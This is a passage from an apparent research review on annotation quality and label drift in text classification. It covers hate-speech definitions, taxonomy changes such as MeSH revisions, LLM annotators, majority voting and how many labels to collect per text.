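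The 17-point gap comes from a single dataset, comments on Fox News articles. Accuracy there was 61.6% with a definition of toxicity in games and 78.4% with a definition of hate speech on Twitter, both from other datasets. On the remaining four datasets, accuracy with the best and worst of the wrong definitions differed by only about 6 to 8 points.

The 5 points for the choice of model, by contrast, are an average over all the datasets. Averaging each definition's accuracy over the datasets where it was wrong gives a range of 76.4% to 82.6%, or 6.2 points. Even this range is too wide, because the averages cover different datasets. The highest, for the Fox News definition, leaves out the difficult Fox News comments because that definition was the right one there, while the lowest, for the gaming definition, includes them. On the four datasets where both definitions were wrong, they average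 81.8% and 80.4%, a difference of 1.4 points.

Adding the right definition to a prompt that had none raised accuracy by an average of 1.7 points across all nine models, and by 2.2 points across the six that the researchers used for their main analysis. Builders are more likely to be considering this change, since few would use a definition from an unrelated project.

The two versions of Llama-3.1 allow a fairer comparison between a definition and a larger model:

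| | Without a definition | With the right definition |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 79.8% | 82.1% |

Adding the definition to the small model's prompt helped about as much as replacing the model with one almost nine times as large from the same family, and doing both helped more. The definition helped most other model families less, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B by 1.1 points. Still, once somebody has written a definition, adding it to a prompt takes very little effort.

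How much a definition helps seems to depend on the task. Most models can already apply a label like "toxic" reasonably well without a definition, but they are unlikely to put the end of a hunger strike under "yield" unless the definition says to. In He and colleagues' experiment, providing the full codebook raised macro F1 by 17.6 points. The effect also varies between models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) broke existing definitions of hate speech into 14 elements, such as the target and the possible consequences. Making the definition more or less specific changed the performance of three LLMs, but not in a consistent way.

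All of these experiments measure agreement with a dataset's existing labels. If the annotators worked from an incomplete codebook, a better definition could lower the score.

### When annotators set different thresholds

Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether a different way of training could make up for disputed labels on the boundary between hate speech and offensive language in HateXplain. They trained three versions of BERT. The first learned from majority votes and the second from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and its prediction was the average of these outputs.

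| | Majority votes | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when votes were split between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on all disputed posts labelled "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in errors on split posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

None of the methods came close to closing the gap between agreed and disputed posts, and the most elaborate one widened it. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from how people made the labels and that changes in training cannot solve it.

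The overlap in the words annotators highlighted supports this view. For 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed on these split posts, at least half of the words that either annotator highlighted were highlighted by both.

But there may not have been any accuracy to recover. The researchers apparently scored the models against the majority label, and annotators had split two to one on every post in the second row of the table. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call such a post hateful and the rest offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority label will be "hate speech" 60% of the time, so even the best possible classifier will be right on only 60% of these posts. Two of the three models already scored about that. If the typical split post is about this contested, better training could not have helped much.

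Accuracy also doesn't capture the benefit of soft labels. A model trained on them should choose the same category as before but with lower confidence, and this is roughly what happened. Lower confidence on disputed posts is useful if a platform sends uncertain cases to a moderator. Averaging the separate outputs for each annotator lowered confidence further, but it also merged the different opinions that the method was meant to preserve, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge.

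They suggest replacing the two categories with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5, and predict that annotators would then disagree less. They have not tested this. A platform that removes hate speech but leaves offensive posts online would still need a cut-off on the scale, and people might disagree about the cut-off instead.

### Prescribing one reading or recording many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should decide in advance whether they want prescriptive or descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one reading, which the codebook sets out in detail. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions and the dataset records the differences.

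The prescriptive approach suits a company that needs a classifier to enforce its content policy. Disagreement then means that an annotator has made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear, and the company can address either problem. Written rules also let outsiders see and criticise the view the classifier applies. However, long guidelines are difficult to write and take training to use, and some gaps will always remain. Somebody must also choose which view to adopt, and may ignore the people the posts target.

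Descriptive annotation suits a researcher who wants to know how different people see the same post, or a company that wants to predict how users will react to its decisions. For instance, it can show that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But it may take dozens or hundreds of annotators per text to represent a population well. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite recruited 641 people and could cover only 15 texts. It is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, and a majority vote would discard the differences that descriptive annotation is meant to capture.

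Röttger and colleagues object most to datasets whose labels neither follow one clear rule nor show the range of opinion. This happens when builders give annotators a vague definition and then take a majority vote.

In one experiment, three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 tweets for hate speech. The group that gave its personal opinion agreed on 73.9% of labels on average, with a kappa of 0.20. The group with detailed guidelines agreed on 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group received only a short definition of hate speech and agreed on 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15, so the short definition did not improve agreement.

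The labels from the detailed guidelines are much more predictable than the personal opinions. By the Cover and Hart inequality, the highest possible accuracy against a randomly chosen annotator is between 94% and 97% for the guideline labels and between 74% and 85% for the opinions. The guidelines had annotators apply rules instead of giving their opinions, and did not make those opinions more alike.

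Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, propose that annotators record which guidelines apply to a text, and that a fixed table then turn those notes into a category. For protests, annotators might record that the participants used violence or that the event took place online. A researcher could then produce labels under ACE's definition or ACLED's without asking anyone to read the articles again. The paper does not test this proposal experimentally, and the method works only for aspects, such as violence, that somebody thought to include in the guidelines.

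### Rewriting an ambiguous taxonomy

Gaps and overlaps are especially common in taxonomies with hundreds of categories. A product catalogue might have a "Design" category under both "Web" and "Fashion". *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (Golde, Jedema and colleagues, 2026) presents TaxMorph, a system that uses an LLM to rewrite such taxonomies.

The LLM receives the whole taxonomy at once and returns a new version of each path, such as "Web > Design". It can rename, move or merge categories, or insert new levels between them. A program matches the LLM's list with the original paths to catch invented or misspelled ones. A person checks close matches, which was necessary in 0.6% of cases. Each text keeps its old label under the new name, so nobody has to annotate it again.

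Golde and colleagues trained a small encoder, DistilBERT, on the original and rewritten taxonomies of three datasets. The table gives the best macro F1 for each.

| Dataset | Original taxonomy | Rewritten taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.457 | 0.475 |
| Books (publishers' descriptions) | 0.583 | 0.612 |
| Web of Science (abstracts of scientific papers) | 0.785 | 0.802 |

The best single set-up raised the average from 0.608 to 0.625, a modest gain that required no new labels or larger classifier. Clearer names probably account for much of the improvement, because the classifier compares each text with the name of each category. When the researchers replaced the original names with numerical codes that showed only a category's position in the taxonomy, the average fell to 0.542.

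Some of the gain may come from how the scores are calculated. In one rewrite of the Web of Science taxonomy, the LLM moved 138 categories and inserted 82 new ones, so the two macro F1 scores may average over different sets of categories. The tests also covered only encoders, which learn from many labelled texts. Nobody checked whether the new categories would make sense to the people who use them.

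TaxMorph can make a category easier to recognise, but it cannot determine where a borderline text belongs. If annotators had labelled some similar books "Thriller" and others "Crime", renaming the two genres would not make the labels consistent.

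## What happens when the categories change after training?

Even a complete codebook can go out of date. When Meta rewrote its rules in January 2025, the correct label for the post "Gay people are mentally ill" changed. No model could have learned the new label from examples that followed the old rules. The posts and the mix of categories also change after training, but not all of these changes make the old labels wrong.

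### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Are the old labels still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The texts | Users invent a new slur | Yes, but they don't cover the new word |
| How common each category is | Hateful posts fall from 15% to 5% of traffic | Yes |
| What a category means | A platform permits a statement it used to ban | Not for texts that the new definition treats differently |
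| The list of categories | A platform adds, splits, merges or retires categories | Not for texts in the affected categories |

Taxonomy drift covers the changes in the last two rows, as well as cases where annotators start to apply an unchanged definition differently. The changes in the first two rows can also lower accuracy, but they don't alter the taxonomy.

Researchers use several names for these changes, and "concept drift" has more than one meaning. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, in *Beyond Annual Revisions*, define it as a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs, and note that others call this concept shift or data set shift. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, describe work that uses "concept drift" for changes in how common each label is. In *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025),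 the drift happens within a single conversation. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking what each one measured.

When a category becomes more or less common, accuracy may rise while the classifier becomes less useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, a classifier found 95 of the 150 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones. If only 50 of the next 1,000 posts are hateful and nothing else changes, the classifier will find about 32 of them and wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but precision falls from 68% to 39% and F1 from 0.66 to 0.48.

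A builder who knows the new share of hateful posts can correct for this without new labels. By Bayes' rule, a post that had a 50% chance of being hateful when 15% of posts were hateful has a 23% chance when 5% are. The builder can adjust every probability this way, provided that hateful and harmless posts each look the same as before.

### When a category splits

Suppose a company sorts customer messages into five equally common categories, one of which is "account access". It then creates a new category, "hacked account", and moves a quarter of the "account access" messages there. The new category therefore holds 5% of all messages.

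A classifier that reproduces the old definitions perfectly now labels at most 95% of messages correctly. Its recall on "hacked account" is 0%, because it cannot output that label, and a quarter of the messages it labels "account access" belong in another category. Macro F1 falls from 1 to 0.81. If the company keeps using its old test set, the classifier will still score 100%.

These figures are the same for a classifier of any size. A larger model can still do better on the messages that did not change category. If it raises accuracy under the old definitions from 90% to 95%, accuracy under the new ones rises from about 85.5% to 90.3%. That is a worthwhile gain, but the larger model would still miss every hacked account.

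New labels would fix this with fairly little work. All the messages about hacked accounts used to be in "account access", so annotators only need to reread messages with that label. To find 100 examples of the new category, they would have to reread about 400 of these messages, instead of 2,000 picked at random. BERT needed roughly 100 examples for an entity type in Tänzer and colleagues' experiments. The company also needs to relabel the "account access" messages in its test set, which are a fifth of the set.

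How much annotators have to reread depends on the revision. Merging two categories requires no rereading, because a program can convert the labels. Neither does retiring a category, if all its texts move to one other category. When a platform relaxes a ban on hateful posts, annotators need to reread only the posts labelled "hateful", but when it tightens the ban, they have to search those labelled "not hateful", which are usually far more numerous.

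### When only the texts change

Alkhalifa and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of time on the texts by keeping the share of each category the same every year. They used three collections with two categories each: tweets for or against gender equality (2014 to 2019), positive and negative tweets (2013 to 2020), and one-star and five-star book reviews (2000 to 2018). They trained classifiers on each year and tested them on every year, then averaged the scores for each gap in years between the training and test data.

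The tweets about gender equality changed the most. Even with BERT, the best language model on this task, performance fell by more than 10% on tweets from five years later. The drop was much smaller for tweets labelled positive or negative. On book reviews, performance stayed level or improved in later years. Book reviewers used a fairly stable vocabulary that shrank over time, while the tweets kept gaining new words.

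Hate speech seems closer to the tweets than to the book reviews. *HALTT* (2026), which introduces a historical dictionary of hateful terms, notes that studies consistently find sharp drops in performance when hate speech classifiers are applied to texts written long before or after their training data.

Alkhalifa and colleagues compared combinations of six word representations and six classification algorithms. Most lost accuracy at a similar rate, whether they started out better or worse, and the most accurate combination in the year of training usually remained the most accurate later. On the book reviews, however, BERT and similar models were more stable than older word representations. The largest models tested were of BERT's and GPT-2's generation, so the comparison does not show how well current LLMs handle new language.

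The experiment may also include some taxonomy drift. The labels for the gender equality tweets came from hashtags that expressed an opinion, so if people began to use a hashtag differently, its meaning as a label would have changed too.

Builders can partly predict this kind of decline without labels. Alkhalifa and colleagues divided the number of words that appear in both the training and test texts by the number that appear only in the test texts. This ratio correlated with performance on the three collections, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.58. But the ratio would not detect a revised definition, because a platform can change its rules while its users write as they did before.

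### Yearly revisions to Medical Subject Headings

Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) is a taxonomy for indexing biomedical articles. It has more than 20,000 headings, and an article can have several. The US National Library of Medicine revises the list every year. The topics of new articles can shift as researchers' interests change. The Library can also change the headings and the rules for applying them, so the same article might receive different headings in different years.

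To measure the effect, Mylonas and colleagues trained BERT on about 304,000 articles from 2013 and tested it on articles from each year up to 2019. They left out the ten most common headings, such as "Humans", took the next 300 from each year, and kept the 198 that appeared in all seven lists. They then compared each heading's F1 from one year to the next.

Average performance hardly changed. The average change per heading ranged from a fall of 0.93% between 2016 and 2017 to a rise of 1.92% the year after. *Technical Report on Dealing with Concept Drift*, by Tsoumakas, Karlos and colleagues, gives absolute changes for the same experiment, which add up to a rise of about 0.004 in F1 from 2014 to 2019.

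Some individual headings changed far more:

| Heading | Years | Change in F1 | Change in the indexing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 2014–2015 | −10% | Indexers stopped using it where a more specific heading applied |
| Base Sequence | 2015–2016 | +49% | None reported |
| Base Sequence | 2016–2017 | −41% | New rule for a related heading, "Molecular Sequence Data" |
| DNA, Bacterial | 2016–2017 | +29% | None found |
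| Computational Biology | 2018–2019 | +129% | None found |

"Rats" is the clearest case of taxonomy drift. The classifier had learned the old rule, and its F1 fell from about 0.72 to 0.64 just as the rule changed. Taxonomy drift is a less convincing explanation for "Base Sequence", where F1 rose 49%, from about 0.23 to 0.34, then fell 41%, to about 0.20. A new rule in 2017 could explain the fall but not the earlier rise.

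The incomplete set of 2016 articles may have caused some of these swings. The indexers had apparently fallen behind, so the dataset contained only about 130,000 articles from that year, while a later version had nearly 500,000. The articles they indexed first may not have been typical. For example, "DNA, Bacterial" appeared 619 times in the 2016 data and 1,706 times in the 2017 data. Tsoumakas and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its change in F1, and call their results preliminary.

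Mylonas and colleagues recommend updating such models regularly, but the stable average is weak evidence for doing so every year. It is also weak evidence against yearly updates, because the experiment included only headings that were common in every year. It therefore could not measure the effect of new, split or retired headings, which are the most likely to cause trouble. The comparisons also begin with 2014, so they would miss any loss between the training year and the next.

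### Annotators and evaluators who change their standards

Annotators can start to apply a category differently even if nobody edits the codebook. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people widened a category as examples of it became rare. In the first of seven experiments, 21 students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students' judgements did not change.

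The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told and paid them to be consistent. Making blue dots more common had the opposite effect. In the experiment closest to text annotation, people read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether to allow each one. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

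Something similar could happen on a social network. If a filter removes most openly hateful posts before annotators see them, the annotators may begin to label milder posts as hateful. A classifier trained on the new labels would then learn a wider category than the codebook describes.

However, rarity does not always widen a category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), a study of people looking for cancerous cells, explains that observers usually become more reluctant to report something when it is rare. Feedback on whether each answer was right can influence which way their standards shift. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor also point to experiments in which the widening appeared in judgements of women's bodies but not men's. A builder should therefore expect annotators' standards to shift, but can't safely assume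 which way.

Drift also appears in ordinary annotation work. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled contrasting phrases in research papers, using labels that included "annoying". One annotator applied this label to 5.6% of phrases from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. The team had analysed the first batch before the annotators labelled the second, and that analysis may have influenced them.

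Hidden repeats gave little evidence of this change. The team showed each annotator 80 phrases twice, and this annotator gave 67 of them the same label both times. Only two phrases changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to distinguish drift from chance. Because the phrases came in random order, the drift should have affected all groups of papers about equally. Comparisons between groups are therefore more reliable than the overall rate, but a classifier trained on both batches would learn a mixture of two standards.

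Evaluators may also change their criteria because of what they learn while grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine people used a tool for checking an LLM's output, most of them on a task where the LLM extracted names from tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for the tool to turn into automatic checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, and these five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people first rejected any output containing a word that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the words be proper nouns.

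Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades. The study had only nine participants, so it cannot show how common this is. If the new criteria are better, the early labels need correcting.

### Can an edited prompt replace new labels?

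An LLM that classifies texts from a prompt seems well suited to changing categories. The company in the earlier example could add a definition of "hacked account" to the prompt and start using the category the same day, without relabelling any training messages. The company would still need some newly labelled test messages to check whether the LLM applies the definition correctly.

Suppose the company's encoder classified 97% of messages correctly before the split, and an LLM given the new definitions classifies 92% correctly in every category. After the split, the encoder's overall accuracy falls to about 92%, the same as the LLM's, but the encoder identifies none of the hacked accounts, while the LLM identifies 92% of them.

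Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) tested a similar case in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*. For six tasks, such as sorting business proposals and customer service dialogues, research assistants revised a codebook over several rounds and then labelled texts with the final version. GPT-4o labelled texts using either an early codebook or the final one. Its kappa against the assistants' labels was between 0.1 and 0.5 higher with the final codebook. Changing the prompt was therefore enough to bring the labels closer to the new definitions.

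However, the early codebooks were less developed than the final ones, so the gain reflects both clearer writing and changed definitions. Even with the final codebooks, GPT-4o's kappas were only 0.34 to 0.63. A model may apply its own version of a category instead of the definition it is given, as in Mishra and colleagues' experiments with altered definitions. In *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, LLMs given no examples applied "suspicious" more broadly than the human annotators did, and adding a few examples to the prompt narrowed the gap.

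Long lists of definitions used to be a problem as well. In *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral-7B the names and descriptions of 77 kinds of banking query. With all of them in one prompt, its macro F1 was 4.0 out of 100. When they instead asked about one category at a time, starting with the one most similar to the query, macro F1 rose to 68.3. An encoder trained on labelled queries scored 93.5. Current LLMs handle long prompts much better than this small model did, so its score of 4.0 is weak evidence of how they would perform.

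*LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, compares LLMs with small models on five legal and biomedical datasets. The small models used active learning, in which a program repeatedly selects the texts that seem most useful to label, experts label them and the model trains on the results. The LLMs did better at the start and again after the data shifted, but the small models overtook them as expert labels accumulated.

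Lu and colleagues therefore combined an LLM, a small model and a switch that sends texts to whichever is currently doing better. In simulated shifts on two mental health datasets, the switch was right 96% to 98% of the time, and the combination did better than either model alone. The shifts changed the statistical properties of the incoming data, and may not represent a revision of the category definitions. After such a revision, I expect the LLM's early advantage to be larger, since it can receive the new definition immediately while the small model has only old labels to learn from.

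An earlier study by the same team illustrates why small models start slowly. In *Human Still Wins over LLM*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters, adding 16 expert labels in each round. One task was to find unfair clauses in terms of service, and about 90% of the test clauses were labelled "None". T5 labelled every clause "None" for the first 20 rounds, or about 320 labels, and then quickly overtook both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A new category that holds only 5% of messages could cause a similar delay, unless annotators look for examples among the messages most likely to belong to it.

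On most of the four tasks, T5 came close to GPT-4 after several hundred labels. Current LLMs are much stronger than GPT-4, so a small model would probably need more labels to catch up today, and on some tasks it might never do so. The small model may also never get ahead if a company revises its categories every month but needs three months to collect enough labels.

### When the LLM itself is withdrawn

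LLM annotators are another source of drift, because many run only on their developers' servers. Cheng and colleagues point out that the developer can withdraw such a model, after which nobody can use it to label new texts or check old ones. A project can replace human annotators by training new people with the same codebook, but another LLM may not apply that codebook the same way. The April 2026 version of their paper gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from its user interface in 2025, restored, and removed again in 2026.

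One safeguard is to replace a closed model with an open-weight one, which anyone can download and keep. Cheng and colleagues looked for such substitutes on their six main tasks and found that an open model, DeepSeek-R1, was the best model on one of them. On each of the other five, at least one open model's accuracy did not differ detectably from that of the best closed model. The table gives the highest kappa that open and closed models reached with the research assistants' labels on those five tasks.

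| Task | Best closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of business proposal | 0.605 | 0.566 |
| Attributes mentioned in product reviews | 0.554 | 0.501 |
| Intention behind a message in a dialogue | 0.427 | 0.251 |
| Whether a product description conveys connectedness | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Type of connectedness | 0.371 | 0.338 |

The open models are close on four tasks, but the difference of 0.18 on dialogue intentions is large. Cheng and colleagues' statistical test compared whether each label was right, which they note can rank models differently from kappa. Each task also had only 200 to 300 texts. If exactly one of two models is right on a fifth of 250 texts, the test would often miss a real gap of five points in accuracy. Finding no difference is therefore not enough to show that a substitute model will give the same labels.

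## Which annotation and monitoring practices improve the labels?

There is plenty of advice on how to get good labels, but few researchers have measured how much each practice helps. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, collected this advice and checked whether 591 papers introducing text datasets had followed it. Klie and colleagues rated about 30% of the roughly 300 papers that used human annotators as subpar, meaning the paper reported no quality checks and at most combined several labels per text.

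Only 22% of the papers with human annotation mentioned a pilot study, 18% mentioned training the annotators, and 18% estimated how many labels were wrong. For 46% of the labelling datasets, it was unclear how the builders turned conflicting labels into one. One researcher did all the rating, and some builders may have taken steps they did not report. But the papers came from leading conferences and mostly described popular datasets, so typical practice may be worse.

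### Piloting the codebook

A builder starts by writing down what each category includes and excludes. Two or more annotators then independently label the same small set of texts, and their disagreements show where the definitions need work. Klie and colleagues advise choosing difficult texts for this pilot, because a random sample can miss rare problems. For example, if a gap in a definition affects 2% of texts, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. But annotators will agree less on difficult texts than on ordinary ones, so a builder who wants to predict agreement in the main project also needs a random sample.

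The next step is to sort the disagreements by cause, for example by asking both annotators which rule they applied. If one overlooked a rule that covers the text, that annotator needs a reminder, and the codebook can stay as it is. If both followed the rules and still chose different labels, as could happen with the quoted slur, the codebook needs a new rule. Sometimes the annotators understand the rule but set different thresholds for hatred, and the builder has to decide whether to impose one threshold or record both opinions.

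Annotators may forget their reasons or invent them afterwards. Ruggeri and colleagues propose that annotators record the relevant guidelines as they work, without ever seeing the categories, so they cannot pick a category first and justify it later. This could also expose disagreements that the labels hide. Two annotators might both consider a post hateful, one because of a slur and the other because of a threat, and they would disagree if the rule on slurs changed.

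Nakamura and colleagues found that rewriting a codebook can greatly improve agreement between annotators. Detailed guidelines had a similar effect in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, but a short definition did not help. Dencker and colleagues revised their codebook during a pilot, but their annotators still disagreed a lot about which tweets were hateful.

The builder should then repeat the pilot with new texts, since annotators may remember their decisions on the old ones. Klie and colleagues suggest that experts or project managers do the first rounds, but warn that these people may rely on knowledge other annotators lack. The people who will label the main dataset should therefore test the codebook too.

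Training also seems to help. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul (2011), which found that annotators agreed more when they had better and more intensive training. Experts need training too, because they may know the subject but not the codebook. Only one paper in the collection mentioned training experts.

### Labelling and adjudication

For the main phase, Klie and colleagues recommend labelling in batches and checking each batch before starting the next. If the quality is too low, the builder can return the batch for correction, retrain the annotators or revise the codebook. A revision may make earlier labels inconsistent with later ones, so somebody has to reread the affected texts. Revising the codebook takes much less work during the pilot, when there are few labels to redo.

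Adjudication turns several labels for the same text into one. The most common method in Klie and colleagues' collection was majority voting (34% of labelling datasets), followed by a decision from a skilled annotator (14%). Only two papers used Dawid and Skene's method.

Voting works well when annotators make independent mistakes. Suppose there are two categories and each annotator is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three annotators is then right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). A majority vote of five is right 94.2% of the time.

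Most of the gain from majority voting disappears when annotators tend to mislabel the same posts. Suppose a quarter of the posts are sarcastic, and each annotator labels 35% of these correctly and 95% of the others. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is usually wrong on sarcastic posts.

| Method | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with shared confusion |
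|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 81.5% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| Two annotators, with an expert settling disagreements | 96% | 89.3% |

The last row assumes the expert is always right. The expert would read 32% of the posts if errors were independent and 18.5% with shared confusion. Having the expert settle disagreements beats voting in both cases, but it leaves every mistake both annotators made uncorrected. Checking a random sample of the agreed labels would at least show how common such mistakes are.

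A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator alone. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among three annotators of different ability. If they are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 91% of the time.

Once the labels are final, Klie and colleagues recommend that experts recheck at least 500 of them to estimate the error rate. The median sample in their collection was 200. They cite TACRED, a dataset for identifying relations in text, as a warning. Its creators inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but another team later checked the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were.

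That gap probably arose because the two teams judged the labels by different standards or because the sample was not representative, and a larger sample would not have fixed either problem. The small sample size cannot explain the gap. If 23.9% of the labels were wrong, 300 random ones would contain about 72 errors, and the chance of finding only 20 would be negligible.

### More labels per text or more texts?

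A builder who can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 posts once or 1,000 posts three times. Suppose the labels are for training, annotators' errors are independent, and 20% of single labels are wrong. Noise at rate r multiplies the data needed by 1/(1 − 2r)², so the 3,000 single labels are as useful as 1,080 correct ones. A majority vote on 1,000 posts leaves 10.4% of the labels wrong, which makes them as useful as about 630 correct ones. Single labels are therefore better if finding and preparing posts is free. Three labels per post are better if finding and preparing a post costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label.

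Sheng and colleagues tested this choice with decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on 12 datasets to which they added random errors. When new examples were free and labels were 80% accurate, labelling new examples worked better than collecting extra labels for an initial set of 50. When labels were only 60% accurate, extra labels for an initial set of 100 worked better. The rule above would favour new examples in both cases, so it may underestimate how sensitive decision trees are to wrong labels. When preparing an example cost three times as much as a label and labels were again 60% accurate, five labels per example beat a single label on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

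These results may not apply to current text classifiers. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman, which found that, with realistic noise, more texts labeled once each were better for fine-tuning language models than fewer texts labeled several times.

Extra labels help more when the builder chooses carefully which examples receive them. Sheng and colleagues compared giving every example the same number of labels with adding labels to examples whose existing labels and predicted category were both uncertain. When individual labels were 60% accurate, the classifiers' average accuracy was 73.7% with equal numbers of labels and 79.5% with targeted labels.

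Relabeling the examples with the most divided labels worked poorly because the same few examples kept getting new labels, while those with three matching labels never got another. If annotators are right 60% of the time and the two categories are equally common, three matching labels are still wrong 23% of the time. Sheng and colleagues' measure of uncertainty therefore also depends on how many labels an example has.

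For test data, Dorner and Hardt prove that collecting one label per text is the best way to find the better of two classifiers, given two categories and a large enough budget. They also calculated the exact chances for almost five billion combinations of settings, including small budgets, and found no meaningful exception. For example, if two classifiers' true accuracies differ by two points and 20% of the labels are wrong, the measured lead is 1.2 points on average. Taking the majority of three labels per text raises the lead to 1.6 points, a factor of 1.3. Labelling three times as many texts once each helps more, because it reduces the random error by a factor of 1.7.

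The proof assumes that label errors do not favour the worse classifier. The audits of RVL-CDIP and ImageNet suggest this assumption can fail, because some models repeat annotators' mistakes more often than others. Collecting more texts with one label each would then only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for expensive texts and for builders who need a classifier's exact accuracy more than a ranking, and they still recommend several labels per text in the pilot. They leave open what happens with more than two categories.

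*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result for human ratings of documents. With the same number of ratings, studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

### When the disagreement matters

Dorner and Hardt assume that each text has a correct label, the one most annotators would choose. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, instead want models to reproduce the whole range of people's answers, and a single label gives little information about that range. They simulated ratings based on real datasets, including one on the toxicity of online comments, to see how much data is needed to distinguish two models reliably. For many measures, even five to ten ratings per text were too few.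 With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per text could give more reliable results than collecting fewer ratings on more texts.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that for each categorical dataset tested, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten annotators per text.

The same team's *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the best number of labels per text depends on the dataset and the measure. The researchers resampled real labels to imitate two models, one that answered as the annotators did and one that did the same but with 30% of its answers altered at random. The table gives the smallest number of labels needed to tell the two models apart and the number per text that worked best.

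| Dataset | Comparing majority labels | Comparing the share of each label |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 500 labels, 1 per text | 500 labels, 9 per text |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 5,000 labels, 40 per text | 1,000 labels, 40 per text |
| D3code (offensive texts, with annotators from 21 countries) | 10,000 labels, 100 per text | 1,000 labels, 100 per text |

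The majority-label results on DICES and D3code seem to contradict Dorner and Hardt's because the experiments differ. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per text, while the simulated models gave as many answers as there were annotators. Extra answers therefore made the models' majority labels more stable, as well as the annotators'.

Builders can also underestimate how many labels they need if they forget that each annotator labels many texts, so one person's unusual habits can affect many labels. In the Toxicity dataset, the same people labelled whole batches of 20 comments. When the researchers took this into account, the smallest number sufficient for comparing majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500.

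### What different checks can detect

Labels can get worse during a project when annotators get tired or change their standards, the codebook changes, or users write about new things. No single check detects all of these problems.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden texts with known labels | Careless annotators and misread rules | Problems that the hidden texts don't cover |
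| A regular sample labelled by two people | Annotators who apply the codebook differently | A change that all annotators share |
| Old texts labelled again | Standards that have shifted over time | Changes in the incoming texts |
| A codebook version number on every label | Labels that follow an outdated rule | Changes in how people apply the same rule |
| The share of texts in each category | Sudden changes in the texts, the labels or the model | A revised rule that the classifier ignores |
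| New texts labelled by experts | A loss of accuracy | Small losses |

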